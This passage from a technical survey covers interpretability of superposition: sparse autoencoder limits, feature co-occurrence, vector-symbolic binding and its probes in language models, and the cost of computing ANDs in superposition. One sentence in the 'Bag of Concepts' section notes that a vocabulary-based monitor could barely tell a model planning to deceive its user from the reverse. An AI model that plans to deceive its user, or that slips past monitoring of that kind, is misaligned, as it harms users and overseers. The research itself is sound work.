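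These measurements describe the SAE's directions, which may not be the network's. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 features in 40 dimensions. The learned directions overlapped least when the SAE used roughly the true number of active features, so a badly chosen sparsity setting can create overlap. The randomly initialised control does not fully rule this out, because the right setting may differ between the two models. Features that never activate are also a problem, because they change the leverage of all the others without affecting anything the SAE computes, and finding them requires activation data.

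### When linear recovery must fail

Leverage also limits how many features can be active before a linear readout fails. Suppose features are either on or off, with at most k on, and a threshold on one inner product has to detect feature i on every such input. This is impossible if some weighted average of activation vectors with the feature on equals a weighted average of vectors with it off. The threshold would have to put the same point on both sides. Borobia and colleagues prove that this happens if hᵢ is at most 1/2 and

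k ≥ 1 + √((m − 1)hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ))

For a feature of average leverage, the right-hand side is roughly 1 + √d when m is much larger than d. This is consistent with the earlier result that a readout that works on every input needs a width that grows almost quadratically with k.

The 40 released matrices reach guaranteed failure at 13 to 45 active features, which is 4 to 40 fewer than for random codes of the same shape. Guaranteed failure means that at least one feature fails on at least one permitted combination of features. That combination may never occur in real text, so the result is a poor guide to typical accuracy. These thresholds are also calculated from the same leverages as R, so they aren't independent of it as evidence.

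The abstract describes the random codes as "still safe" where the released dictionaries fail, but the formula can only prove that a code fails, not that it is safe. For random codes with 400 neurons and 800 features, an exact calculation found the first failures at about 9 active features, while the formula proves failure only at around 30. At the 50 or 64 active features for which the SAEs were built, the formula proves failure for nearly every feature of the random codes too.

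Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks to study the effect of the training loss. Most had twice as many features as neurons, and their task was to apply a ReLU to each feature value. Some minimised squared error and others the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. The limit in the table is the exact number of active features below which linear detection works for every feature and every combination.

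| Directions | R, 50 neurons | R, 400 neurons | Limit, 50 neurons | Limit, 400 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with squared error | 18.6 | 32.3 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Trained with fourth-power error | 1.0006 | 1.0001 | 4.49 | 10.51 |
| Random | 1.0187 | 1.0025 | 3.16 | 8.91 |

Training with squared error made some features' directions much shorter than others, so those features were hard to read. The fourth-power networks and the random codes both had ratios close to 1, but the trained directions tolerated more active features. This advantage grew from 1.3 features at 50 neurons to 1.8 at 200, then fell to 1.6 at 400, so it may not persist in large models. When the researchers kept random directions fixed and trained only the readout, the limit stayed near that of an untrained code, which shows that the improvement came from the learned directions.

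### Features that occur together

Dependence between features is the other way in which the typical-case formulas can fail. The variance of the interference on feature i is the sum, over all pairs of other features j and l, of

(bᵢ·wⱼ)(bᵢ·wₗ)Cov(fⱼ, fₗ)

If the features are independent, only the terms with j = l remain. Suppose two features have variance 1 and each shifts the readout by 0.1 when active. If they are independent, they add 0.02 to the variance. If their values are always equal, they add 0.04, but if one of the overlaps is negative, the two shifts cancel and add nothing. Shi and colleagues also stress that a bound on overlaps gives a bound on error only once the feature covariance is fixed.

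To test whether features are independent, a researcher can compute the interference on real inputs, then shuffle each feature's values separately across inputs and compute it again. Shuffling preserves how often each feature is active but removes the relationships between features, so the change in interference measures the effect of those relationships. The test uses estimated feature values, so decoding errors affect the result.

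Interference may also be correlated with the feature being read, and then it can help. Suppose two features always have the same value f, and a single neuron stores both with weight 1/√2. The neuron's activation is (f₁ + f₂)/√2, and multiplying it by 1/√2 to read out either feature gives (f₁ + f₂)/2 = f. Each readout gets half of its value from its own feature and half from interference. In coding terms this is the worst possible codebook, because two messages share a codeword, but it makes no errors on the inputs that occur.

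Prieto and colleagues show that this works in general for a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it without a nonlinearity. If the feature values vary along at most d independent directions, the best such network projects them onto those directions and reconstructs them exactly. The interference on feature i is then (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is proportional to the feature's own value. Real text has this structure only approximately. The remaining interference acts as noise, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove much of it.

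The floor still holds, but it applies to readouts that give the right value when a feature is active alone. In the two-feature example, such a readout would return 2f on every real input. The lower bound that grows almost like k² also still holds, because it covers combinations that never occur in the data. On familiar data, the required width depends on how many independent directions the features vary along, and the numbers of features and active features no longer determine it.

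The arrangement also keeps the weights small. The squared weights add up to m when each feature has its own direction of length 1, but only to d for the projection. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why penalising large weights encourages clusters of related words. Neither paper tests it, but clusters may also contribute to the uneven leverage in released dictionaries, since features that share a single direction have a total leverage of at most 1.

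The same mechanism also arranges features in circles. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and the two directions that capture most of this variation arrange the months in a circle. In an artificial version with 12 features, networks with a ReLU output and fewer than 6 neurons also learned the circle. Networks with 6 to 10 neurons put features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and with 12 neurons each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

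A circle alone doesn't prove that features occur together. Networks trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, also form circles, although no two numbers in their training data are correlated. These networks represent the sine and cosine of an angle because the calculation uses them. To tell whether a circle reflects co-occurrence or a calculation, an interpreter has to check whether the features occur together in the pattern the geometry suggests.

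### Why rare combinations suffer

In the two-feature example, suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Both readouts then return 0.5, so the first is too low and the second should be 0. The code depends on feature 2 to supply the other half of the signal. This dependence may also explain some of the failures on new combinations in the previous section, although the features in those synthetic experiments had random directions.

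The networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia word lists behave similarly. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the networks explained more than half of the variance on held-out text, but almost none when each word was the only input. "Christmas" alone produced an output of about 0.2 instead of 1. For both "Beatles" and "Christmas", context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out passages that contained the word. The negative bias prevents false alarms when a passage has the usual context but not the word itself. It also lowers the output when the word appears in an unusual context.

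Rare features are affected most because giving them their own directions does little to reduce the network's training loss. In a network with 200 neurons, words from medicine, astronomy and chemistry formed separate clusters even though the network reconstructed many of them poorly. A direction in a sensible cluster may therefore mostly encode the topic. To find out whether it also encodes the specific feature, an interpreter has to test it on texts where the feature appears without the others that usually accompany it, and on texts where those others appear without the feature.

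## Decoding bound pairs with vector-symbolic operations

Suppose a layer has features for red, blue, square and circle. A picture of a red square and a blue circle activates all four, and so does a picture of a blue square and a red circle. Even a perfect decoder with the correct dictionary returns the same list for both pictures, because the list doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape. Researchers call this missing information "binding". Sentences raise the same problem, because "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words.

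A network could give each combination of colour and shape its own feature, such as "red square". That fits the linear model, but 100 colours and 100 shapes would need 10,000 unrelated directions, and knowing the direction for "red square" would not help a decoder find the direction for "red circle". Vector-symbolic architectures (VSAs) compute the direction for a pair from the vectors of its two parts. The dictionary still has 10,000 columns, but 200 vectors and one fixed operation generate all of them.

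### Tensor products

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, from 1990, describe a structure as a set of roles and the fillers that occupy them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a fraction, in which the number 3 can fill the role of numerator. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Their tensor product is the table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r, and the sum of these tables represents the whole structure:

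T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ

To find the filler of role j, the decoder multiplies T by an unbinding vector uⱼ that has an inner product of 1 with rⱼ and 0 with every other role vector. The terms for the other roles are then zero, so the result is exactly fⱼ. Such unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

The drawback of tensor products is that they grow with each binding. If the filler and role vectors have 1,000 entries each, a bound pair has a million, and binding that pair to a third vector of 1,000 entries gives a billion. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* presents VSAs as a family of methods that keep the advantages of tensor products without this growth.

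### Binding at a fixed length

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the early 1990s, bind two vectors of length d by circular convolution. Entry j of the result is

a₁bⱼ₋₁ + a₂bⱼ₋₂ + … + a_d bⱼ₋d

where the positions of b wrap around at the end. Each entry adds up one wrapped diagonal of the tensor product table, which compresses d² numbers into d. The compression loses information, so unbinding returns the right filler plus noise.

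A simpler VSA, Multiply-Add-Permute, uses random vectors of +1s and −1s and binds them by multiplying matching entries. For example, binding a = (1, −1, 1, −1) and b = (1, 1, −1, −1) gives a∘b = (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying by a again returns b exactly, because every entry of a squares to 1. For long random vectors, the product is nearly perpendicular to both a and b, so a decoder can distinguish the pair from either vector.

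Bundling then adds the pairs. The first picture becomes

s = red∘square + blue∘circle

To find the red shape, the decoder multiplies s by the vector for red, which gives square + red∘blue∘circle. The second term resembles none of the basic vectors and acts as noise. A clean-up step compares the result with every vector in the codebook, which Kleyko and colleagues call the item memory, and returns the closest one, square. For the other picture, the same steps return circle.

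Binding each value to a general role would not distinguish the two pictures, because both would give the sum colour∘red + shape∘square + colour∘blue + shape∘circle. The roles have to differ between the objects, or each colour has to be bound directly to its shape.

Multiplication also ignores order, since a∘b equals b∘a. The remaining VSA operation, permutation, fixes this by rearranging a vector's entries, for example by shifting them all one place. Clarkson and colleagues encode a symbol's position j in a stored sequence by shifting its vector j places.

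### Ten pairs and fifty pairs

Take d = 1,000 and ten role-filler pairs, with a random ±1 vector for every role and every filler. The stored vector is

s = r₁∘f₁ + r₂∘f₂ + … + r₁₀∘f₁₀

Multiplying s by r₁ gives f₁ plus nine products such as r₁∘r₂∘f₂. The clean-up step scores each of 10,000 candidate fillers by taking its inner product with this result and dividing by d. The correct filler scores 1, plus noise from the nine products. Each product contributes the mean of 1,000 random signs, so the total noise has a standard deviation of √(9/1000), or about 0.095. A wrong filler's score is only noise, which comes from all ten terms and has a standard deviation of 0.1.

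The decoder fails only if some wrong filler beats the right one. A standard, slightly high estimate for the largest of n noise scores is √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which is 4.3 for 10,000 candidates. The best wrong filler therefore scores about 0.43, far below 1. Treating the noise as Gaussian gives the share of correct answers for larger sums:

| Pairs stored | Typical noise on a wrong filler | Estimated largest wrong score | Fillers decoded correctly |
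| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.43 | Nearly 100% |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 97% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 73% |

With 50 pairs, the chance of decoding all of them correctly is practically zero. Reducing the error rate to 1% would take about 2,600 dimensions, according to the earlier capacity formula of Frady and colleagues. Binding does not increase this requirement, because each pair behaves like one active feature with a random direction.

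### Factoring a product of unknown vectors

Unbinding requires knowing one member of the pair. If s = a∘b∘c, where each factor comes from its own codebook of 100 vectors and all three are unknown, checking every combination would take a million comparisons.

Resonator networks, which Paxon Frady, Spencer Kent, Bruno Olshausen and Friedrich Sommer introduced in 2020, usually need far fewer. They keep a guess for each factor. At the start, each guess is the sum of its whole codebook, reduced to signs, so every candidate is present at once. To update the guess for a, the network multiplies s by the current guesses for b and c, which would leave exactly a if both were right. It then scores the result against the 100 candidates for a, adds the candidates together with their scores as weights, and keeps the signs:

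â ← sign(AAᵀ(s∘b̂∘ĉ))

Here the columns of A are the candidates for a. The guesses for b and c are computed in the same way. A better guess for one factor reduces the noise on the other two, so the guesses tend to improve together until they stop changing. Each round checks 300 candidate vectors instead of a million combinations. But the process may never settle, and it becomes unreliable when the codebooks are too large for the vector's length. It also can't determine signs completely, since flipping the signs of two factors leaves the product unchanged.

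A resonator requires the codebook for every factor and the exact binding operation, but someone interpreting a trained network has to estimate the codebooks and has no guarantee that the network binds by multiplication.

### Looking for VSA operations in GPT-2

In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024), Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues looked for vector-symbolic operations in the weights of GPT-2 small. They counted any sum of nearly perpendicular vectors as bundling, and multiplication by a nearly orthogonal matrix as binding. If M is such a matrix, the sum Mc₁ + c₂ records that c₁ came first, and multiplying by the inverse of M recovers c₁. On this reading, an attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) unbinds vectors from earlier tokens, bundles them, and binds the result before adding it to the residual stream.

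They tested near-orthogonality by multiplying the transpose of each matrix by the matrix. For the word embeddings, the attention matrices and the output weights of the feedforward layers, the products had large diagonal entries and small entries elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because random matrices pass the same test. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04.

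In their other experiments, they tried to match each neuron's input weights with an unweighted sum of word embeddings. In the first layer, the cosine similarity was at least 0.5 for more than 80% of neurons. In the middle layers, where the sums could also include output directions from earlier components, 30–50% of neurons reached 0.3. These figures need a comparison with chance. If GPT-2's 50,257 token embeddings were random directions, the sum of the ten best matches for a random weight vector would reach about 0.4, and the sum of the best 40 about 0.6.

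The contents of the sums are more convincing than the scores, because chance would not produce such coherent lists. One first-layer neuron matched a sum of first names such as "Chris", "Kevin" and "Jeff", and another matched words related to news, including "CNN" and "NBC". The lists are evidence of bundling, but none of these tests shows that GPT-2 uses matrix multiplication to track which filler belongs to which role.

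### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, took a different approach. They didn't look for VSA vectors inside the model but trained a separate network, the encoder, to translate activations into them. The training texts were analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", without the last word. For this text the encoder had to produce the signs of

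denmark∘krone + mexico∘peso

using a codebook of 2,996 random ±1 vectors with 4,096 entries each. The encoder's input came from the last token in the upper half of the model's layers. To reduce it to a single vector, Bronzini and colleagues grouped similar layers into five clusters and added up the cluster averages. The encoder itself had 55 to 71 million parameters. To read the answer, they multiplied its output by the vector for "Mexico" and looked for the closest concept in the codebook.

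On held-out texts in the training format, the encoder got 92–94% of the signs right. It got 75% right when Bronzini and colleagues scrambled its inputs, so the baseline is 75% rather than 50%. This is probably because two random signs cancel half of the time. If these ties count as −1, three quarters of the target entries are −1, and an encoder that always outputs −1 scores 75%.

The main test covered 114,099 analogies in a new format, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". The table gives the percentage of texts for which each method found the missing word. The vocabulary readout, also called the logit lens, converts the activations of intermediate layers directly into next-word predictions. In the SAE columns, a success means that the missing word is among the labels of the 10 or 100 most active features.

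| Model | Model's own top prediction | Vocabulary readout | SAE, top 10 | SAE, top 100 | Hyperdimensional Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 26.7 | 30.0 | 6.3 | 40.2 | 69.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 36.9 | 41.3 | 20.5 | 86.3 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 35.2 | 46.7 | 59.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Phi-4 | 51.9 | 58.5 | 74.9 | 91.8 | 88.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 52.9 | 71.4 | 52.6 | 89.3 | 87.9 |
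| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 77.3 | 60.4 | 92.3 | 86.6 |
| Average | 35.2 | 54.2 | 45.7 | 82.1 | 83.2 |

The probe beat the vocabulary readout on every model. Llama 4 Scout's own score is misleadingly low because its top prediction was a blank space in 76% of cases. Results also varied by topic. On Llama 4 Scout and OLMo-2, the probe found no concept in about 90% of mathematical analogies, compared with 1% of those about word endings.

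The comparison with SAEs is less fair. The probe learned from labelled examples with a fixed list of concepts, while an automatic method named the SAE features after the words they promoted. The probing method also selected the concept to unbind by checking which one gave the best match to the prompt's concepts or the correct answer, although in about 80% of cases this was the obvious one, such as "Mexico".

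### Where the decoded pairs could come from

For three reasons, the probe's accuracy doesn't support the conclusion that language models bind concepts as a VSA does.

The encoder may have memorised the answers, since the test texts contained the same pairs as the training texts in a new format. If the activations contained only "Mexico" and "currency", a large encoder could still output mexico∘peso. In two controls by Bronzini and colleagues, scrambling the activations reduced the success rate to 8.0%, and unbinding with unrelated concepts reduced it to 9.9%. These controls show that the output depends on the activations, but an encoder that looked up memorised pairs would pass both. A stricter control would retrain the encoder with a random currency assigned to each country and measure how often it returns these false pairs. If it did so almost as often as it returns the real ones, the accuracy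 would mostly reflect what the encoder had memorised.

Even an encoder that memorised nothing might not need binding information from the activations to pair the items correctly. Given the unordered list "Denmark, krone, Mexico, peso", anyone who knows the currencies can match each one to its country. A better test would use pairs that general knowledge can't settle, such as "Alice lives in Rome and Bob lives in Oslo", and include the swapped version of each text.

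Finally, the researchers chose multiplication as the encoder's output format. An encoder can convert any format that preserves the pairs into elementwise products, so its success doesn't show that the model itself multiplies. If a second encoder, trained to produce Plate's circular convolutions, did equally well, we could not infer from their accuracy which operation the model uses, if it uses either.

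Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot test causes, because it only translates from the model's activations to VSA vectors. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a decoder to translate VSA vectors back into activations and used it to switch the language of generated text. This experiment shows that VSA vectors can help steer a model, but it didn't involve any pairs. Their second set of experiments, on question answering, used bundling without binding.

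### Swapping the binding

We can test binding directly by editing a model's activations to change only how the concepts are paired. If the model then answers according to the new pairing, the edited part of the activations controls binding.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, ran this test on small networks they trained from scratch. A typical input is "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the correct output is "tall". The words here stand in for arbitrary tokens, which were paired differently each time, so the networks could not answer from general knowledge. The test builds on work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that language models add the same identifying vector, a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute. "Alice" and "friendly" share one ID, and "Bob" and "tall" share another, so swapping the IDs should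 make the network answer "friendly".

It did so in 100% of cases, in both a transformer and a feedforward network without attention. The training data mattered more than the architecture. The rate fell to 44% when each token could appear only as an entity or only as an attribute, and it was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens.

A binding ID works differently from a VSA product. If we added up all the vectors in the example, we would get Alice + friendly + Bob + tall plus two copies of each ID, and the pairing would be lost. IDs work because the network keeps a separate vector for each token and can find the one with a matching ID. To decode such pairs, an interpreter should therefore compare IDs across tokens instead of unbinding a single vector.

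### Binding in larger language models

In longer texts, one ID per entity is not enough, because each entity can have several attributes. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied passages that state, for example, where several people were born and where they live now. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, a linear method could read two numbers from the activation at each attribute: the entity's place in the order of mention and the relation's place. Two to five dimensions were enough to represent both, and the attributes formed a grid with one cell for each combination of entity and relation.

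Dai and colleagues then moved activations within this grid. Shifting the relation number by one lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Large disturbances within the grid's dimensions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbances in random dimensions had little or no effect. These results are much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the changes had the specific effects the proposed format predicts.

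Order of mention is not the whole story, however. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They copied the last token's activation from one prompt into another, choosing the prompts so that each possible mechanism predicted a different answer. Suppose the receiving prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea. The other prompt asks about Ann, who comes second there and loves pie. The copied activation could then lead to three answers:

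- "Jam", if it points to the second entry in the list.
- "Ale", if it points to whatever Ann loves.
- "Pie", if it points directly to that word.

All three mechanisms contributed. In Gemma 2 2B with 20 entries, position dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the rest were entries close to the expected position. In VSA terms, neighbouring positions have overlapping role vectors, so unbinding one also returns fillers from its neighbours. A formula that combined all three mechanisms predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. A decoder built around a single binding operation would miss much of this behaviour.

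### Testing for tensor products

Separate vectors for each token don't help when a single activation has to summarise a whole sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied this case with sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". They fitted a tensor product model to the activations at the full stop:

h = W(f_actor⊗r_subject + f_see⊗r_verb + f_chef⊗r_object) + b

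Here ⊗ is the tensor product, flattened into a vector. The fit determines the matrix W, the constant b, and all the filler and role vectors. It explained over 60% of the variance in three language models and over 90% in three sentence-embedding models.

Activation patching copies an activation from one prompt into another, for example to replace the actor with a linguist. Zhang and McCoy also made this change by calculating it from the fitted vectors, and its effects across layers and tokens had a correlation of at least 0.9998 with those of ordinary patching.

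These results show that the fitted changes work, but they don't show that the model uses tensor products. In the patching experiments, each filler vector had 128 entries, and there were only 82 fillers (77 occupations and 5 verbs). Because the vectors had more entries than there were fillers, the formula can assign an unrelated direction to every combination of word and role, just as a dictionary with separate features for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" would. Unlike such a dictionary, a tensor product predicts combinations absent from the fitting data. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy withheld some combinations and found that the fit generalised to them.

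The same formula suggests a more demanding test. To turn "the actor will see the chef" into "the chef will see the actor", one would add

W((f_chef − f_actor)⊗(r_subject − r_object))

This swaps the two roles without adding or removing a word. If the model then answered questions as though the chef had seen the actor, and the swap also worked for words that never appeared as subjects in the fitting data, that would be good evidence for a shared format of roles and fillers.

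### When readable roles are not the ones in use

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, examined whether a vocabulary-based readout preserves binding. Each token in the vocabulary has a direction in the residual stream that tends to make the model produce that token. They used orthogonal matching pursuit to approximate each activation vector with up to 16 of these directions, then trained linear probes to tell who acted on whom, for example whether the doctor treated the nurse or the reverse, a task where chance accuracy is 50%.

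| Probe input | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full activation vector | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Part explained by vocabulary directions | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| Remainder | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |

The vocabulary directions therefore show which concepts are present but very little about their roles. A monitor relying on them could hardly distinguish a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model.

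The high scores for the full activation vector also didn't carry over to a new word pair. When the probe was trained on doctor/nurse and teacher/student sentences and tested on driver/passenger sentences, its accuracy at the last token fell to 28%, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probing setup. Still, these data don't support the VSA account, in which role vectors work for any filler and should have let the probe transfer to the new pair.

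They also pushed activations along a direction associated with the agent role. This changed the models' answers, but an equally large push along the direction for someone not in the sentence, such as a chef, had just as large an effect on their measure of binding, so the changed answers are not evidence of binding. This negative result is uncertain, because a separate check that the edits were strong enough failed on all three models.

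Removing the ten most active vocabulary directions at the entity's token gave a clearer result on Gemma-3-27B-IT. Its accuracy on roles fell from 99% to 74%, but it still matched people to their professions with 92% accuracy, and removing random directions did almost no damage to binding. Qwen3.6-27B showed almost no such loss. Gemma-3-12B lost accuracy on both roles and professions, so the damage was not specific to binding. Gemma-3-27B-IT is the largest Gemma model tested and the only one of the three models with instruction tuning, so repeating the test on its base version would show which difference matters.

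## What it costs to compute on stored features

Besides storing features, a network has to derive new ones from them, such as "red square" from "red" and "square". The simplest derivation is a logical AND, which is on exactly when both of its inputs are on. Computing the AND of every pair among 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons if each AND had its own neuron. Computation in superposition means computing more functions than there are neurons by having the functions share neurons. This saves many neurons, but computing features still requires a much larger network than storing them, because the weights have to encode which features to combine.

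### The universal AND construction

The standard version of this task is the universal AND problem, which Adam Newgas's *Compressed Computation* (2025) credits to Hänni and colleagues (2024). The input has m features, each on or off, with at most k on at once. A single layer of d ReLU neurons has to produce activations from which a linear readout can obtain the AND of any pair of features.

Their solution connects each neuron to each feature at random, with probability p. Each connection has weight 1 and each neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron connected to n active features outputs ReLU(n − 1). This is 0 when one of its features is active and 1 when two are. We read "A and B" by averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both A and B.

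Take m = 1,000 features, d = 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05. About 500 neurons connect to A, and about 25 of those also connect to B. With three features active in total, the readout for A and B has these average values:

| A | B | Other active features | Average readout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | on | 1 | 1.05 |
| on | off | 2 | 0.10 |
| off | off | 3 | 0.007 |

The errors come from neurons that also connect to a third active feature. Suppose A and C are on and B is off. A neuron that connects to all three receives 1 from A and 1 from C, so it outputs 1, just as it would if A and B were on. About one in twenty of the 25 neurons connects to C, so C adds 0.05 to the readout on average. Each additional active feature adds the same amount, so the false value averages (k − 1)p when only one of A and B is on.

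A threshold of 0.5 works well in this example. When both features are on, every neuron in the average outputs at least 1, so the readout never misses a true AND as long as some neuron connects to both. Its only errors are false alarms, as with a Bloom filter. A Poisson approximation gives about 0.1 false alarms per input across all 499,500 outputs. With 11 active features, however, the average false value reaches 0.5, so this threshold becomes useless.

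More neurons reduce the error. If we quadruple d and halve p, each pair still shares about 25 neurons, but the false value halves. For fixed k and an error of at most ε, the required width grows like 1/ε² and depends on m only through powers of ln m. The proof sets p to about (ln m)²/√d so that every pair shares enough neurons. In the example, p would then be almost 0.5, which is far too high, so the guarantee holds only at much greater widths.

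These widths assume that every input feature has its own dimension. If the inputs are in superposition too, the theorem for one layer gives a width of order √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For deep circuits with m values at each step, the width is of order k²m^(2/3), and the network needs extra layers to remove accumulated errors. Training may also find a different solution. The forum post *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a small network that learned a dense circuit, in which every neuron helps compute every output.

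### Why the weights set the limit

The neuron count for the universal AND construction leaves out the readouts, which makes computing seem to take almost as few resources as storing. The layer doesn't single out any pair, so each of the 499,500 readouts needs its own list of about 25 neurons, for a total of about 12 million entries. A later layer that needs certain ANDs must hold the matching lists in its weights.

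Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, turned this observation into a lower bound. They consider a fixed architecture that has to perform any task in a family, depending only on how its parameters are set. A task here is an ordered list of q ANDs, each of a different pair of the m features. Two different lists give different outputs on some input, so they cannot use the same parameter settings. An architecture with B bits of parameters has only 2^B settings, and therefore

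B ≥ log₂(number of tasks in the family)

The first AND can use any of m(m − 1)/2 pairs, the second any of the remaining pairs, and so on. When q is much smaller than the number of pairs, specifying the list takes about q log₂(m²/2) bits. In general, it takes on the order of q log q bits. A network made of a constant number of d × d matrices, with a constant number of bits per weight, has on the order of d² bits. Its width d must therefore be at least on the order of √(q log q), so it can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features.

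A matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights at 16 bits each has about 268 million bits. Identifying one pair among a million features takes 39 bits, so the matrix can specify at most about 7 million ANDs. For a layer of the same width, the packing formula from the section on capacity guaranteed room for 6 × 10¹⁶ directions at a coherence of 0.2. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number it can compute grows more slowly than the square of the width.

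Computing on stored features takes many bits because the network has to address the features, even when there is no logic to compute. Adler and Shavit also study a network that only moves each of its m features to a new position. There are m! possible rearrangements, so specifying one for a million features takes about 18.5 million bits. Doubling the number of features more than doubles this number of bits but hardly changes the width needed for storage.

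The limit remains even if the network is allowed some mistakes. Suppose it may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, with ε below 1/2. Adler and Shavit treat each task as a codeword whose symbols are the correct outputs on all possible inputs. If two tasks differ on more than a fraction 2ε of inputs, no single parameter setting can be accurate enough for both, just as a received word cannot be close to two codewords that are far apart. When ε is low enough for the ANDs to remain distinguishable, enough tasks differ this much to give the same order of growth. The argument holds for any activation function or wiring, even for inputs with only two active features.

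Whether the outputs are ordered matters more. If later layers can use the ANDs in any order, specifying them takes fewer bits, and the limit in the 4,096-neuron example rises from about 7 million to about 16 million.

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in the family. It implies that almost all of these tasks need long descriptions, but some may need very short ones. For example, "combine each feature with the next one on the list" specifies a million ANDs in a few words. The universal AND layer also computes one fixed function, and it uses fewer neurons than the lower bound would allow. Adler and Shavit point out that the layer can do this because it gives every input and output its own dimension, whereas their neuron bound assumes square matrices between compressed vectors.

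Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reached a similar conclusion by packing many small networks into a large one. The number of small networks that fit depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count.

The number of parameters therefore roughly limits how many features a network can compute separately. For features in the residual stream, the count includes the weights in every earlier layer, since all of them can contribute. If a dictionary for a small network contains billions of features, either many of them follow shared rules or the network doesn't compute most of them individually. Some may be by-products of random mixing that a readout can find but the network never uses. A later section discusses this problem.

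### Computing any chosen list of ANDs

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any list of q ANDs without errors, using a constant number of layers and on the order of √q log q neurons. This exceeds their lower bound by a factor of only √(log q).

The main technique gives each output its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. The network stores its inputs as overlapping patterns of neurons and then computes the ANDs in three steps:

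- It estimates each input by averaging the neurons in its pattern, and adds the estimates for A and B to the channel for "A and B". A bias of −1 and a ReLU leave a value near 1 on the channel only if both inputs are on.
- It averages over each channel to obtain the outputs, which spreads out the noise from overlapping channels.
- It stores the outputs as new overlapping patterns, and further thresholds remove the remaining noise.

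The network can compute the estimates and averages without forming vectors with m or q entries. No nonlinearity acts on these long vectors, so one can multiply the matrices on either side of them in advance, leaving only d × d matrices in the finished network.

Output channels work when each input takes part in at most q^(1/4) ANDs. An input with more ANDs would send its signal to too many channels. When both inputs of a pair exceed this limit, the construction uses reusable patterns attached to the inputs, as in universal AND. Pairs with only one input above the limit need a third method. A later section covers the search for output channels in trained networks.

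The construction assumes very few features are active. Extending it from two active features to k multiplies the width by a factor of order k2^k log m. For k = 20, k2^k is about 21 million, so the construction is far from practical for the activity levels in the earlier examples.

### The expected number of errors and the chance of having none

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler system in which the required width can be calculated precisely, including the constants. A vector of d entries stores m on/off features along random Gaussian directions, with exactly k active. Each pair of features has its own threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the inner product of the stored vector with the sum of the pair's directions, wᵢ + wⱼ, exceeds a bias θ. The width d counts only the entries of the stored vector, not the threshold units, of which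 there are about 5 billion for 100,000 features.

Without interference, a pair would score 0, 1 or 2, the number of its features that are on. The midpoint bias, between 1 and 2, is therefore 1.5. Interference adds noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/d) to each feature's reading, and a pair's score includes the noise from both its features.

Suppose we want the layer to compute all the ANDs reliably. This could mean that the expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero, or that the probability of having every output right goes to one. With λ₁ = √(2 ln k) and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)), Li and colleagues obtain these widths to first order:

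| Bias | Requirement | Width | k = 20, m = 100,000 | Limit for very large m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midpoint | Expected errors vanish | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 4,640 | 16k ln m |
| Midpoint | Every output right | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 4,200 | 8k ln m |
| Best | Expected errors vanish | 2k(√2·λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 3,130 | 4k ln m |
| Best | Every output right | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 2,950 | 2k ln m |

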